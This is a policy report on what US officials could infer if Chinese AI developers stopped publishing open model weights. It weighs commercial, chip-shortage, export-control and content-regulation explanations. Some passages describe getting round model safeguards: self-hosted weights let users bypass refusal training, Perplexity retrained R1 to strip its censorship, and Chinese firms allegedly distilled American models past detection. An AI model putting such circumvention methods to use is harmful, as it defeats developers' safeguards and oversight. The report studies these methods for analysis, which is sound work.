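# What US policymakers could infer if Chinese AI developers stopped publishing their best models' weights

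## Open weights in China and what counts as withholding them

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run or alter the model without asking the company that made it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Most of the leading Chinese developers have published theirs, most visibly since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download.

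Such models are called open-weight, and the Chinese ones have spread far beyond China. They made up 41% of worldwide downloads of open models in a spring 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, overtaking American models for the first time (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). In July 2026, the top five models by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

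If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models' weights, officials in Washington would notice quickly but would have to guess why. The developers might want more money, be short of chips, be under orders to stop, or be afraid of what they had built, and each reason would call for a different American response. As of early December 2026, there has been no general stop. But one prominent developer, Z.ai, launched its newest model in November without publishing the weights, and Beijing has drafted export rules that cover AI models.

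### Weights and API access

The alternative to publishing weights is to offer access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer sends text over the internet, and the model processes it on the developer's servers and returns an answer. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can charge for each request, keep logs, refuse some customers or whole countries, and change the model quickly.

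DeepSeek did the last of these in September 2026. On 10 September, it announced a new model, V4.1-Flash, and told customers that from the 14th it would use that model to answer every API request for its previous flagship, V4 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). Anyone who had built a product on V4 Pro through the API had four days' notice, while anyone who had downloaded its weights could keep running it.

The same property makes publication irreversible. A developer can take down its own download page, but it can't remove the copies other people have saved or the altered versions they have made. The licences also seldom give developers much scope to withdraw permission. V4.1-Flash came out under the MIT License, a short standard text that permits commercial use, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, an article on the technology site VentureBeat (Franzen, 2026).

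Publishing weights also makes safeguards less effective. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, found that one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that this makes little difference when users host the model themselves, because they can bypass the safeguards entirely. A company that sells only API access can fix a dangerous gap the day it learns of it, but one that publishes the weights has to fix it before release.

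Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes hardware that hobbyists do not own. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a parameter is one number in the file), according to Park (2026), *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*. At one byte per parameter that is 2.8 terabytes, so just loading the model would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Cloud companies, universities, large firms and governments have such hardware, and most other people use open-weight models through one of them.

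Chinese companies often call their releases "open source", but the term usually overstates what they disclose. By the standard distinction, which Lv draws, a fully open-source developer discloses the training data, the complete code and the training process as well as the weights. An outsider with only the weights can use and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### The developers and their record

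Four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, generally publish the weights of their flagship models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within NIST, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model from any Chinese developer at the time of its release in November 2025. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released its flagship GLM-5 under the MIT License. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, about twice the 355 billion of its earlier flagship, GLM-4.5.

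Chinese officials seemed pleased with open releases. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government advertised the free weights as a selling point in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, a page on a city website. A municipal press page is weak evidence of what the central government wants, though it suggests that nobody had yet told the city to avoid publicizing such releases.

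Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has been more selective. It published Qwen models in many sizes but kept the top tier, called Max, for paying customers until 13 August 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has published the least. It sold the flagship versions of its Doubao model through its own app and cloud service. Seed-OSS, the best-known language model whose weights it released in 2025, had only 36 billion parameters.

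The main releases since R1 are these:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | Launch and weights 20 January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 1 trillion | Launch and weights 6 November 2025 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | Launch and weights 11 February 2026 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Preview April 2026, official version 13 August 2026 |
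| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Launch 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Weights 13 August 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Unchanged from GLM-5.2 | Launch 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later |
| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | Launch and weights 10 September 2026 |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | Undisclosed at launch | Launch 23 November 2026, without weights |

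A model's total size determines how much memory it needs but is a weak guide to how good it is. All the recent flagships have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights on any given piece of text (95 billion in Qwen3.8). V4.1-Flash beats V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, although V4 Pro is about three times as large (V4 Pro's size comes from PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

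Two Chinese developers have begun to leave longer gaps between launching a model and publishing its weights, but it would be hasty to read this as the start of a wider retreat from open weights. Through the first half of 2026, developers usually published weights at launch. Then Moonshot scheduled a gap of up to eleven days for Kimi K3, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch and released GLM-5.4 without giving a date for its weights. DeepSeek, however, published V4.1-Flash's weights on the day it launched the model. It also issued a revised V4.1-Flash in October, which Brand and Lambert (2026) listed first in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, their regular survey of open models.

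### Degrees of withholding

In this report, withholding means that a developer has finished a model whose weights it would previously have published, but does not publish them. ByteDance has not usually published the weights of its flagship models, so another closed model from ByteDance would not count. DeepSeek said in September that a larger V4.1-Pro was still to come, and it is not withholding that model while the model is unfinished. However, US policymakers cannot tell from the outside whether an unreleased model is unfinished or withheld.

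The mildest form of withholding is late release. In August, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them. How much a delay matters to outsiders depends on how fast the field moves. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in cyber capability. Two weeks hardly matter on that scale. A six-month delay would leave the public with an old model, and a developer could delay every release that long while still saying that it publishes its weights.

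A developer can also publish only smaller versions of its models, as Alibaba did before August. Outsiders then lose whatever the large model can do that the small one can't, which may be very little or a great deal. Withholding is harder to notice when a model improves after its first release. DeepSeek's preview of V4 Pro scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, and the official version four months later scored 62.7, according to Lv. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai likewise got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 purely by fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. A company could therefore publish an early version, sell a much better one under the same name, and keep its reputation for openness. DeepSeek did not do this, but an official who checked only model names would miss it if another company did.

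GLM-5.4 is the current example of API access without weights. At launch Z.ai offered it only to subscribers of its Coding Plan, a paid service for programmers, as TechNode reported in *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). In *GLM-5.4*, the programmer Willison (2026), who had to subscribe to try the model, described it as not yet open and quoted Z.ai's promise to open the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". A day later, Europa Press called the weights closed in the headline of *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026). Both descriptions fit the facts, and which one to use depends on whether one believes the promise. Z.ai kept its word on GLM-5.3 within two weeks, which is some reason to believe it.

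Foreigners can still learn a good deal about a model they reach only through an API, but their view is partial and the developer sets the terms of access. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also wrote that they could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

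If a developer served only customers in China, foreign testers would lose most of their access to its models. They would have to work from published benchmark scores, what Chinese customers let slip, or accounts obtained under false names. If the developer released nothing at all and ran a model only inside the company or for a single state client, outsiders might not know the model existed. They would have to rely on indirect signs such as chip purchases, hiring and gaps in a once regular release schedule.

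### Securitization and danger

Much American writing on this subject would describe a Chinese retreat from open weights as "securitization". The term comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who defined it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state, to justify measures beyond normal politics. They call this a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only if the relevant audience accepts it. They set aside whether the threat is real, because they were studying how an issue comes to count as a security issue.

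Policy writers use the word more loosely, for any case in which a state treats a matter as one of national security and claims exceptional control over it for that reason. The looser sense is the practical one here because the 1998 definition requires an audience that accepts the argument, and in a one-party state that audience may be a handful of officials whose agreement leaves no public trace. EconoTimes reports that China's Ministry of Commerce calls its current review of export technologies routine. The 1998 definition might exclude a licence that an official issues under ordinary procedure, even though such a licence could keep a model's weights in China.

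In either sense, securitization describes how a state behaves and does not by itself show what the model can do. Announcement 48, the draft export rules of October 2026, belongs to a package that covers solar power technology along with AI, although nobody thinks solar panels are dangerous. A state may guard a technology because it earns money or keeps a rival dependent, and it could guard a harmless language model for the same reasons.

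A developer can also worry about a risk before its government does. Z.ai attributed the August delay to its own alarm about GLM-5.3's hacking skills. That was two months before the ministries published their draft, which does not name the model.

### Six explanations

If a Chinese flagship failed to appear, then, six explanations would be worth considering:

- The business explanation: the developer expects to earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away.
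- The shortage explanation: there is nothing to publish, because the developer lacks the chips or training data to finish the model on time.
- The content-regulation explanation: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public AI services, has put pressure on the developer over what the model says or enables inside China.
- The export-control explanation: the state guards the weights as a national asset and will not let them go abroad.
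- The military explanation: the developer has reserved the model for defence or intelligence use.
- The safety explanation: the developer judges the model's capabilities too dangerous for a release that it cannot take back.

Unlike the other explanations, the shortage explanation involves no withholding under the definition above. It belongs on the list because outsiders see the same absence of published weights.

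Several of the six explanations can be true of one model. Z.ai sold GLM-5.4 by subscription, as a company short of revenue would, and promised safety work before opening the weights. It also launched the model five weeks after the ministries published draft rules. By EconoTimes' account, those rules would treat sending a restricted model abroad for local use as an export, but not serving it through an API. A commercial motive, a real fear of misuse and caution about the coming rules could all have contributed to Z.ai's decision, so good evidence for any one of them would do little to rule out the other two.

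## Business reasons: selling access and running short of chips

Private companies sometimes stop publishing weights without any government telling them to. Mistral, a French developer, became known in 2023 for its open-weight models, but in February 2024 it offered its new flagship, Mistral Large, only to paying customers. Chinese developers need revenue too, so a US official who noticed that one had withheld a new model's weights should probably consider the business explanation first. How plausible that explanation is depends on what a developer gains by giving away a model that was expensive to train.

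### What a developer gains by publishing

Publishing weights brings in users who won't use a Chinese company's API. Many American firms won't send confidential documents to a server in Beijing, but they can run the model on their own machines or rent it from an American cloud company. Z.ai and Moonshot have both supplied open models to US clients, according to Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst cited in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

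Those clients mostly pay whoever hosts the model, so the developer gets little besides publicity, though publicity can be valuable to a small company. Few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek before it published R1, and a week later its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented people. Recruitment still mattered in June 2026, when DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

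Publishing weights also lets other companies serve customers the developer can't. Chinese companies have been short of chips for running models for years. Fortune (2024) described firms rationing their AI services, including the livestreaming platform Kuaishou, which had to limit its number of users. When R1 became famous, DeepSeek ran so low on servers that in February 2025 it stopped letting API customers buy more credit. By then, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their own clouds. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private, many of the customers it turned away would have gone to a competitor's model.

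### What publication costs

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and that company has no training costs to recover. By DeepSeek's own figures, a host as efficient as DeepSeek could have charged 80% less than the list price of its R1 model and still covered the cost of its chips. In March 2025, DeepSeek published accounts for one day of running R1 and its sister model V3. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 if every customer had paid R1's full price. Actual revenue was much lower, because DeepSeek gave away a lot of use and discounted the rest.

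Competitors can also take the developer's users in China. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, put R1 into its own chatbot, Yuanbao, in February 2025 and advertised it heavily. In early March, Yuanbao passed DeepSeek's app in Apple's Chinese download chart.

A developer could try to recover some of this money through the licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, and a stricter one could demand a share of hosts' revenue. This weakens the business explanation, because a company worried only about rival hosts could publish on commercial terms and keep most of the publicity. But withholding the weights would be much easier than enforcing those terms, since a start-up in Beijing would struggle to find out what a data centre in Texas was running and struggle even more to collect payment.

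### When withholding starts to pay

Some simple arithmetic shows when the costs overtake the gains. Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve K million tokens a month (a token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which developers bill), and that it can sell all of that capacity whether or not it publishes. Publication then costs it, each month:

K × (price per million tokens if it alone has the weights − price if others can host the model)

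If rival hosts push the price from $3 to $1 per million tokens, a developer that serves a trillion tokens a month loses $2 million in monthly revenue, and one that serves ten trillion loses $20 million. Publishing the weights brings both developers about the same fame and job applications, so a developer has more reason to withhold its weights as its capacity grows.

The price difference depends on how good the free alternatives are. Customers won't pay much more for a closed model that is about as good as one they can download, so a Chinese developer gains little from withholding its weights while three or four competitors publish models of similar quality. It gains much more when its model is clearly better than every open one. A developer near the frontier can charge prices closer to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gives up more revenue by publishing.

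One developer's decision therefore affects the others. If DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing, the free alternatives to Z.ai's models would be worse, so Z.ai could charge more for a closed model and might stop publishing too. Several Chinese developers could close their models within a few months of each other without an order from Beijing, so the timing alone would not prove there was one. But developers would also have a reason to keep publishing, because the last company to do so would have every user of open models to itself. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger.

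The companies' finances show how much business each could protect by withholding weights. Z.ai's prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing reports 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million), against 2.2 billion yuan of research and development spending. About 85% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. The cloud business, which includes API access, made roughly no gross profit in the first half of 2025, after a long price war among Chinese developers, so withholding weights then would have protected almost no profit. Z.ai's Coding Plan subscriptions gave it a business more worth protecting, and it released GLM-5.4 to those subscribers first.

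MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Z.ai. Its prospectus reports $53.4 million of revenue for the first nine months of 2025, about 71% of it from consumer apps such as Talkie, where users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. MiniMax published the weights of its text models but was already keeping its Hailuo video models closed, and nobody in Washington treated the closed models as a national security matter.

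For Alibaba, a free model is closer to advertising, because the company rents out servers and people who adopt Qwen need somewhere to run it. Its cloud division took in 39.8 billion yuan in the quarter that ended in September 2025, over 100 times what Z.ai earned in all of 2024. Alibaba can afford to lose API fees on Qwen if enough users become cloud customers. But additional customers are worth less if it has no servers to rent them. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba now expects its cloud growth to slow over the coming year and not return to its earlier pace until 2028.

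A stock exchange listing could make a company more or less likely to stop publishing its weights. Shareholders want revenue, and a listed company must disclose its losses. But a listing also raises cash that lets the company put off earning money. Semafor reports that Z.ai planned to spend the proceeds of a further, domestic listing on pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that exceeds human capabilities.

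So far there is little evidence that commercial success leads developers to stop publishing weights. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5 a month after its stock market listing, and those of two more flagship models by the end of August. Alibaba, which has more computing capacity than any of the start-ups and had kept its Max models closed for years, published the weights of Qwen3.8 in August too. GLM-5.4 is the only recent case that fits the business explanation well, and Z.ai has promised to publish its weights. Developers can also easily reverse these commercial decisions, as Mistral did when it resumed publishing the weights of its largest model in December 2025.

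### Why scarce chips can favour publication

The same arithmetic is also an argument against the business explanation. American export controls keep K small for Chinese developers. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses little by publishing weights that let others serve the rest, and it still gets the publicity. Z.ai was in this position in January 2026, when a shortage of computing power led it to cut daily sales of new Coding Plan subscriptions to a fifth of their earlier level. It published GLM-5's weights three weeks later.

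A chip shortage can also be a reason not to publish. A company with few chips and many customers can raise its prices, but only if those customers have nowhere else to go. Publishing gives them an alternative, because American hosts with plenty of Nvidia chips can then sell the same model for less. Whether a shortage favours publishing therefore depends on whether the company could otherwise have charged more. It mostly couldn't while comparable open models exist, and the case for publishing seems stronger to me than the case against it only in that situation.

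Tighter American controls would also make Chinese models less competitive. If the models fell further behind the American frontier, customers would pay less for exclusive access to them, so withholding the weights would protect less income. Developers that cared only about money would therefore probably finish fewer models, and finish them later, but still publish the weights. If a developer finished a strong model during a severe chip shortage and then refused to publish its weights, the refusal would be harder to explain on commercial grounds, unless the developer had moved well ahead of its Chinese competitors.

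### Models that are late or unfinished

All of this concerns chips for running models. Developers also need chips to train them, and a shortage of training chips may leave them with no finished model to publish or withhold. The shortage explanation has become much more plausible since September 2026, because the US government and American developers have each cut off something Chinese developers used in training.

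Earlier controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rented the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The government's new rule, which took effect on 19 November, targets this renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt.

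"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and the threshold is about 758 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the equivalent for Nvidia's newer B200 as roughly 330 chips. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

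That is enough computing power to train a model that was good two years ago, but only slowly. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. Training it on 758 chips would take about 153 days without interruption, not counting the failed experiments that come before a final run. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and needed less than two months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as V3, and a developer that had to train a model that large with computing power below the threshold would probably fall far behind.

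The rule also requires a separate licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the supplier meets reporting conditions. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

American developers had started their own crackdown in September, against distillation. A developer distils a stronger model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This can replace a lot of expensive work, such as paying experts to write solutions or letting a model find them by trial and error. Distillation works best when the stronger model shows its reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

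Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic tied more than 23 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused Moonshot-linked users of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the firms they accuse. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed its work, which suggests that it was distilling.

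Chinese researchers describe several of these safeguards in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). The newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could help to identify a model trained on it, and they give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Weaker answers may do more damage than a ban, because a developer may not notice for some time that its training data is poor. These defences also give Chinese developers a commercial reason to withhold their own weights. A company that offers only an API can watch for copying and block it. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and collect as many answers as they like.

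### What the restrictions have done so far

The effects appeared first at Moonshot. In the week the government announced the rule, the company dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Parekh writes that most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were outside China and that these had been vital for training Kimi K3. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, but the remote-access rule applies there too. If it lost all its computing power abroad, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

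Z.ai is less exposed to the rule because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. But its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, and one of Reuters' sources partly attributed the delay to the distillation safeguards. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a reworked version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Companies that can't afford a large new training run may rework existing models more often.

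Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, and Alibaba said it would train its next model on Chinese chips (EconoTimes reports both). These are public statements by large listed companies, so they are better evidence than anonymous remarks about a competitor. They aren't conclusive, because a company that has fallen behind for other reasons would also prefer to blame Washington. Moving to Chinese chips can also delay a model, because engineers have to rewrite and retest software built for Nvidia chips.

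In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones and that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. Several news summaries repeat the estimate, but it seems to come from a single report, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, so they don't independently confirm it. The estimate is also narrower in scope than some headlines suggest, because the researchers made it a month before the rule on overseas data centres. That rule and a block on distillation could together produce a longer lag, though Chinese developers could shorten it by paying for training data or getting more out of Huawei's chips. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), experts told AFP that the restrictions also give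 Beijing more reason to speed up the development of its own advanced chips.

### Mistaking American controls for a Chinese decision

According to the summary of the November rule, the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. If the rule works, some Chinese flagship models will come out late and others won't come out at all. Someone who watches only the download pages couldn't distinguish this from a decision in Beijing to keep the best models secret.

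Suppose Moonshot has not released Kimi K4 by May 2027 because it is short of chips. An official wrongly concludes that Moonshot has built something dangerous or that the army has taken the model, and argues for tighter chip controls. The tighter controls delay the next model too, and the official counts that delay as more evidence of secrecy. Nothing in this sequence would correct the official's error, because each new restriction causes more delays like the one that seemed to justify it.

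Officials could also make the opposite mistake. If Beijing did order developers to withhold their best models, officials in Washington might credit export controls for the lack of releases while the models ran on servers inside China. A company under such an order could use a chip shortage as an excuse. Chinese companies' explanations for delays are therefore of limited use, even when they are true.

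The Commerce Department is better placed than most to tell the difference. The rule obliges chip exporters and data centres to investigate who their customers are, and licence applications should show roughly how much computing power Chinese developers are losing abroad. Officials could use this to estimate which models the loss should delay, and by how much, before deciding that a delay needs another explanation. The estimate would be rough, because they know much less about the chips inside China. A researcher cited by EconoTimes divided that stock about equally between Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips, and was especially unsure about the smuggled share.

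The distillation safeguards are a better explanation for delays this autumn than the licensing rule is. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have until mid-February to get their licences, so the rule can't yet have forced them to end those contracts, although it has already stopped expansion plans such as Moonshot's. Much of the training for a model that was due in December 2026 would also have taken place before the rule existed. Neither the safeguards nor the rule can explain why Z.ai has not published the weights of GLM-5.4, which it has finished and is already selling.

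## Pressure from China's internet regulator

A Chinese developer with good commercial reasons to publish a finished model's weights might still withhold them because a regulator objected. The regulator most likely to object is the CAC, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission. Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control political content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

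An agency with that purpose has reason to dislike open weights, because it can't recall them after they are published. But its existing rules mostly regulate services rather than published weights.

### What a service must do

The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA translation, 2023), which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 9 makes a provider legally responsible as the producer of the content its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

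A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which could describe almost any popular chatbot, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. The company writes a self-assessment of more than 100 pages covering its training data, content tests and emergency plans, according to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026). A company that skips this step risks fines, suspension or removal from app stores. Products that only call an already filed model through an API have a lighter procedure, called registration.

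Filing is laborious, but many companies complete it. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported that 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 products had completed a registration by the end of October. Sun gives 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so the CAC has accepted about 50 filings a month this year. It also acts against products already on the market. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

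The content tests come from a national standard in force since November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to leaking trade secrets. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so that a developer can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

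The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering. A developer therefore can't pass by putting a keyword filter in front of an uncensored model, and has to train the model to give acceptable answers. If it later publishes the same weights, they will reflect that training.

Providers must also label what their models generate. The 2023 measures required this for content such as images and video. Rules in force since September 2025 extend this to text, and they require a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata.

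### Whether the duties apply to published weights

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly, but the ministries dropped "develops" and the indirect services from the final version. The earlier wording might have reached developers who only publish weights.

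Selling access through an API counts as providing a service under Article 22. The rules therefore apply fully to a closed model offered to the Chinese public, but not to a file uploaded to Hugging Face. Zhu Yue, a law scholar at Tongji University, and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the journal *Science* in October 2025. They wrote that releasing a model on GitHub or Hugging Face requires no filing, according to the Xinhua article *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025).

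The other rules have a similar scope:

| Rules | In force | Who must comply | Publishing weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate media or text in China, and companies that supply their technology | Unclear |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Services to the mainland public, including through an API | Not covered |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Online services and platforms | Not covered |
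| National content standard | November 2025 | Service providers | Not covered |
| Measures on human-like chatbots | July 2026 | Services to the mainland public that offer continuing emotional interaction | Not covered |

The "unclear" entry reflects a filing requirement described in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law. Under the deep synthesis provisions, "technical supporters" of a service must file their algorithms as well as the service itself. A developer that helps a Chinese company install its model would probably count as a technical supporter. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download has a good argument that it doesn't, but the CAC could disagree. The newest rules are clearer in scope. The Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) again refers to services for the public inside China.

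Most developers publish weights and run a chatbot, so they need a filing for the chatbot anyway. When another company hosts the model, that company has the duties of a provider. Tencent is responsible for the output of R1 in its Yuanbao app, even though DeepSeek trained the model.

The content standard also shows how the CAC could regulate downloadable models. The standard has special rules for services that run a model on the user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, screen the output with an updated list of keywords, keep safety logs and send out patches. Nobody can enforce these conditions on a file of weights alone. If the CAC applied the conditions to every downloadable model, it would in effect ban open weights without mentioning them.

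### What the safety framework says about open models

The CAC's published views on open weights have so far been much milder than that. In September 2025, two bodies under it released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. One risk is that a defect in a popular base model spreads to everything people build on it. Another is that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" The proposed countermeasure is only to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from these models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It would not stop developers from publishing weights.

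Chinese frameworks can quickly become binding standards, though. This framework's first version came out in September 2024, and by January 2025 the responsible committee had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Officials who wanted to restrict open weights could therefore cite the sentence about malicious models as a precedent.

### How the CAC could still cause withholding

The best argument for the content-regulation explanation starts with how easily others can remove a model's political training. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. The CAC had spent two years making developers build political limits into their models, and a foreign company undid much of that work in a few weeks. Anyone in China who obtained the new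 weights could run them without a filter, a usage log or an account.

Developers might also fear liability for what other people do with their models. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* summarizes guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. Under the guidance, liability normally requires fault, and courts should consider how far each party could foresee and control the risk. A developer that publishes weights can foresee misuse, because it knows that users can remove the safeguards. But it can't control the copies, which should count in its favour unless a court decides that giving up control was itself the fault. The court chose fault as the general rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation, so the guidance looks more reassuring than threatening, though a cautious company lawyer might still prefer not to be the first to test it.

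However, the CAC would not need a court or a new rule to stop a release. Every developer with a Chinese chatbot depends on the agency's continued approval, so an official who disliked a planned release could phone the developer. Sun argues that Chinese AI companies follow the state's priorities without being ordered to because they depend on the state for market access, subsidies and customers. If so, a developer might withhold its weights because it had guessed what the CAC wanted, and there might be no instruction for anyone to discover.

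This plausibly explains how the CAC could stop a release, but not why it would start doing so now. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all published weights while depending on the CAC, and officials have known since R1 1776 that retraining can remove political limits. Policy analysts warned in July 2026 that a regulatory shift might be imminent, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all published the weights of major models in the following two months.

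### Why dissidents may not worry Beijing

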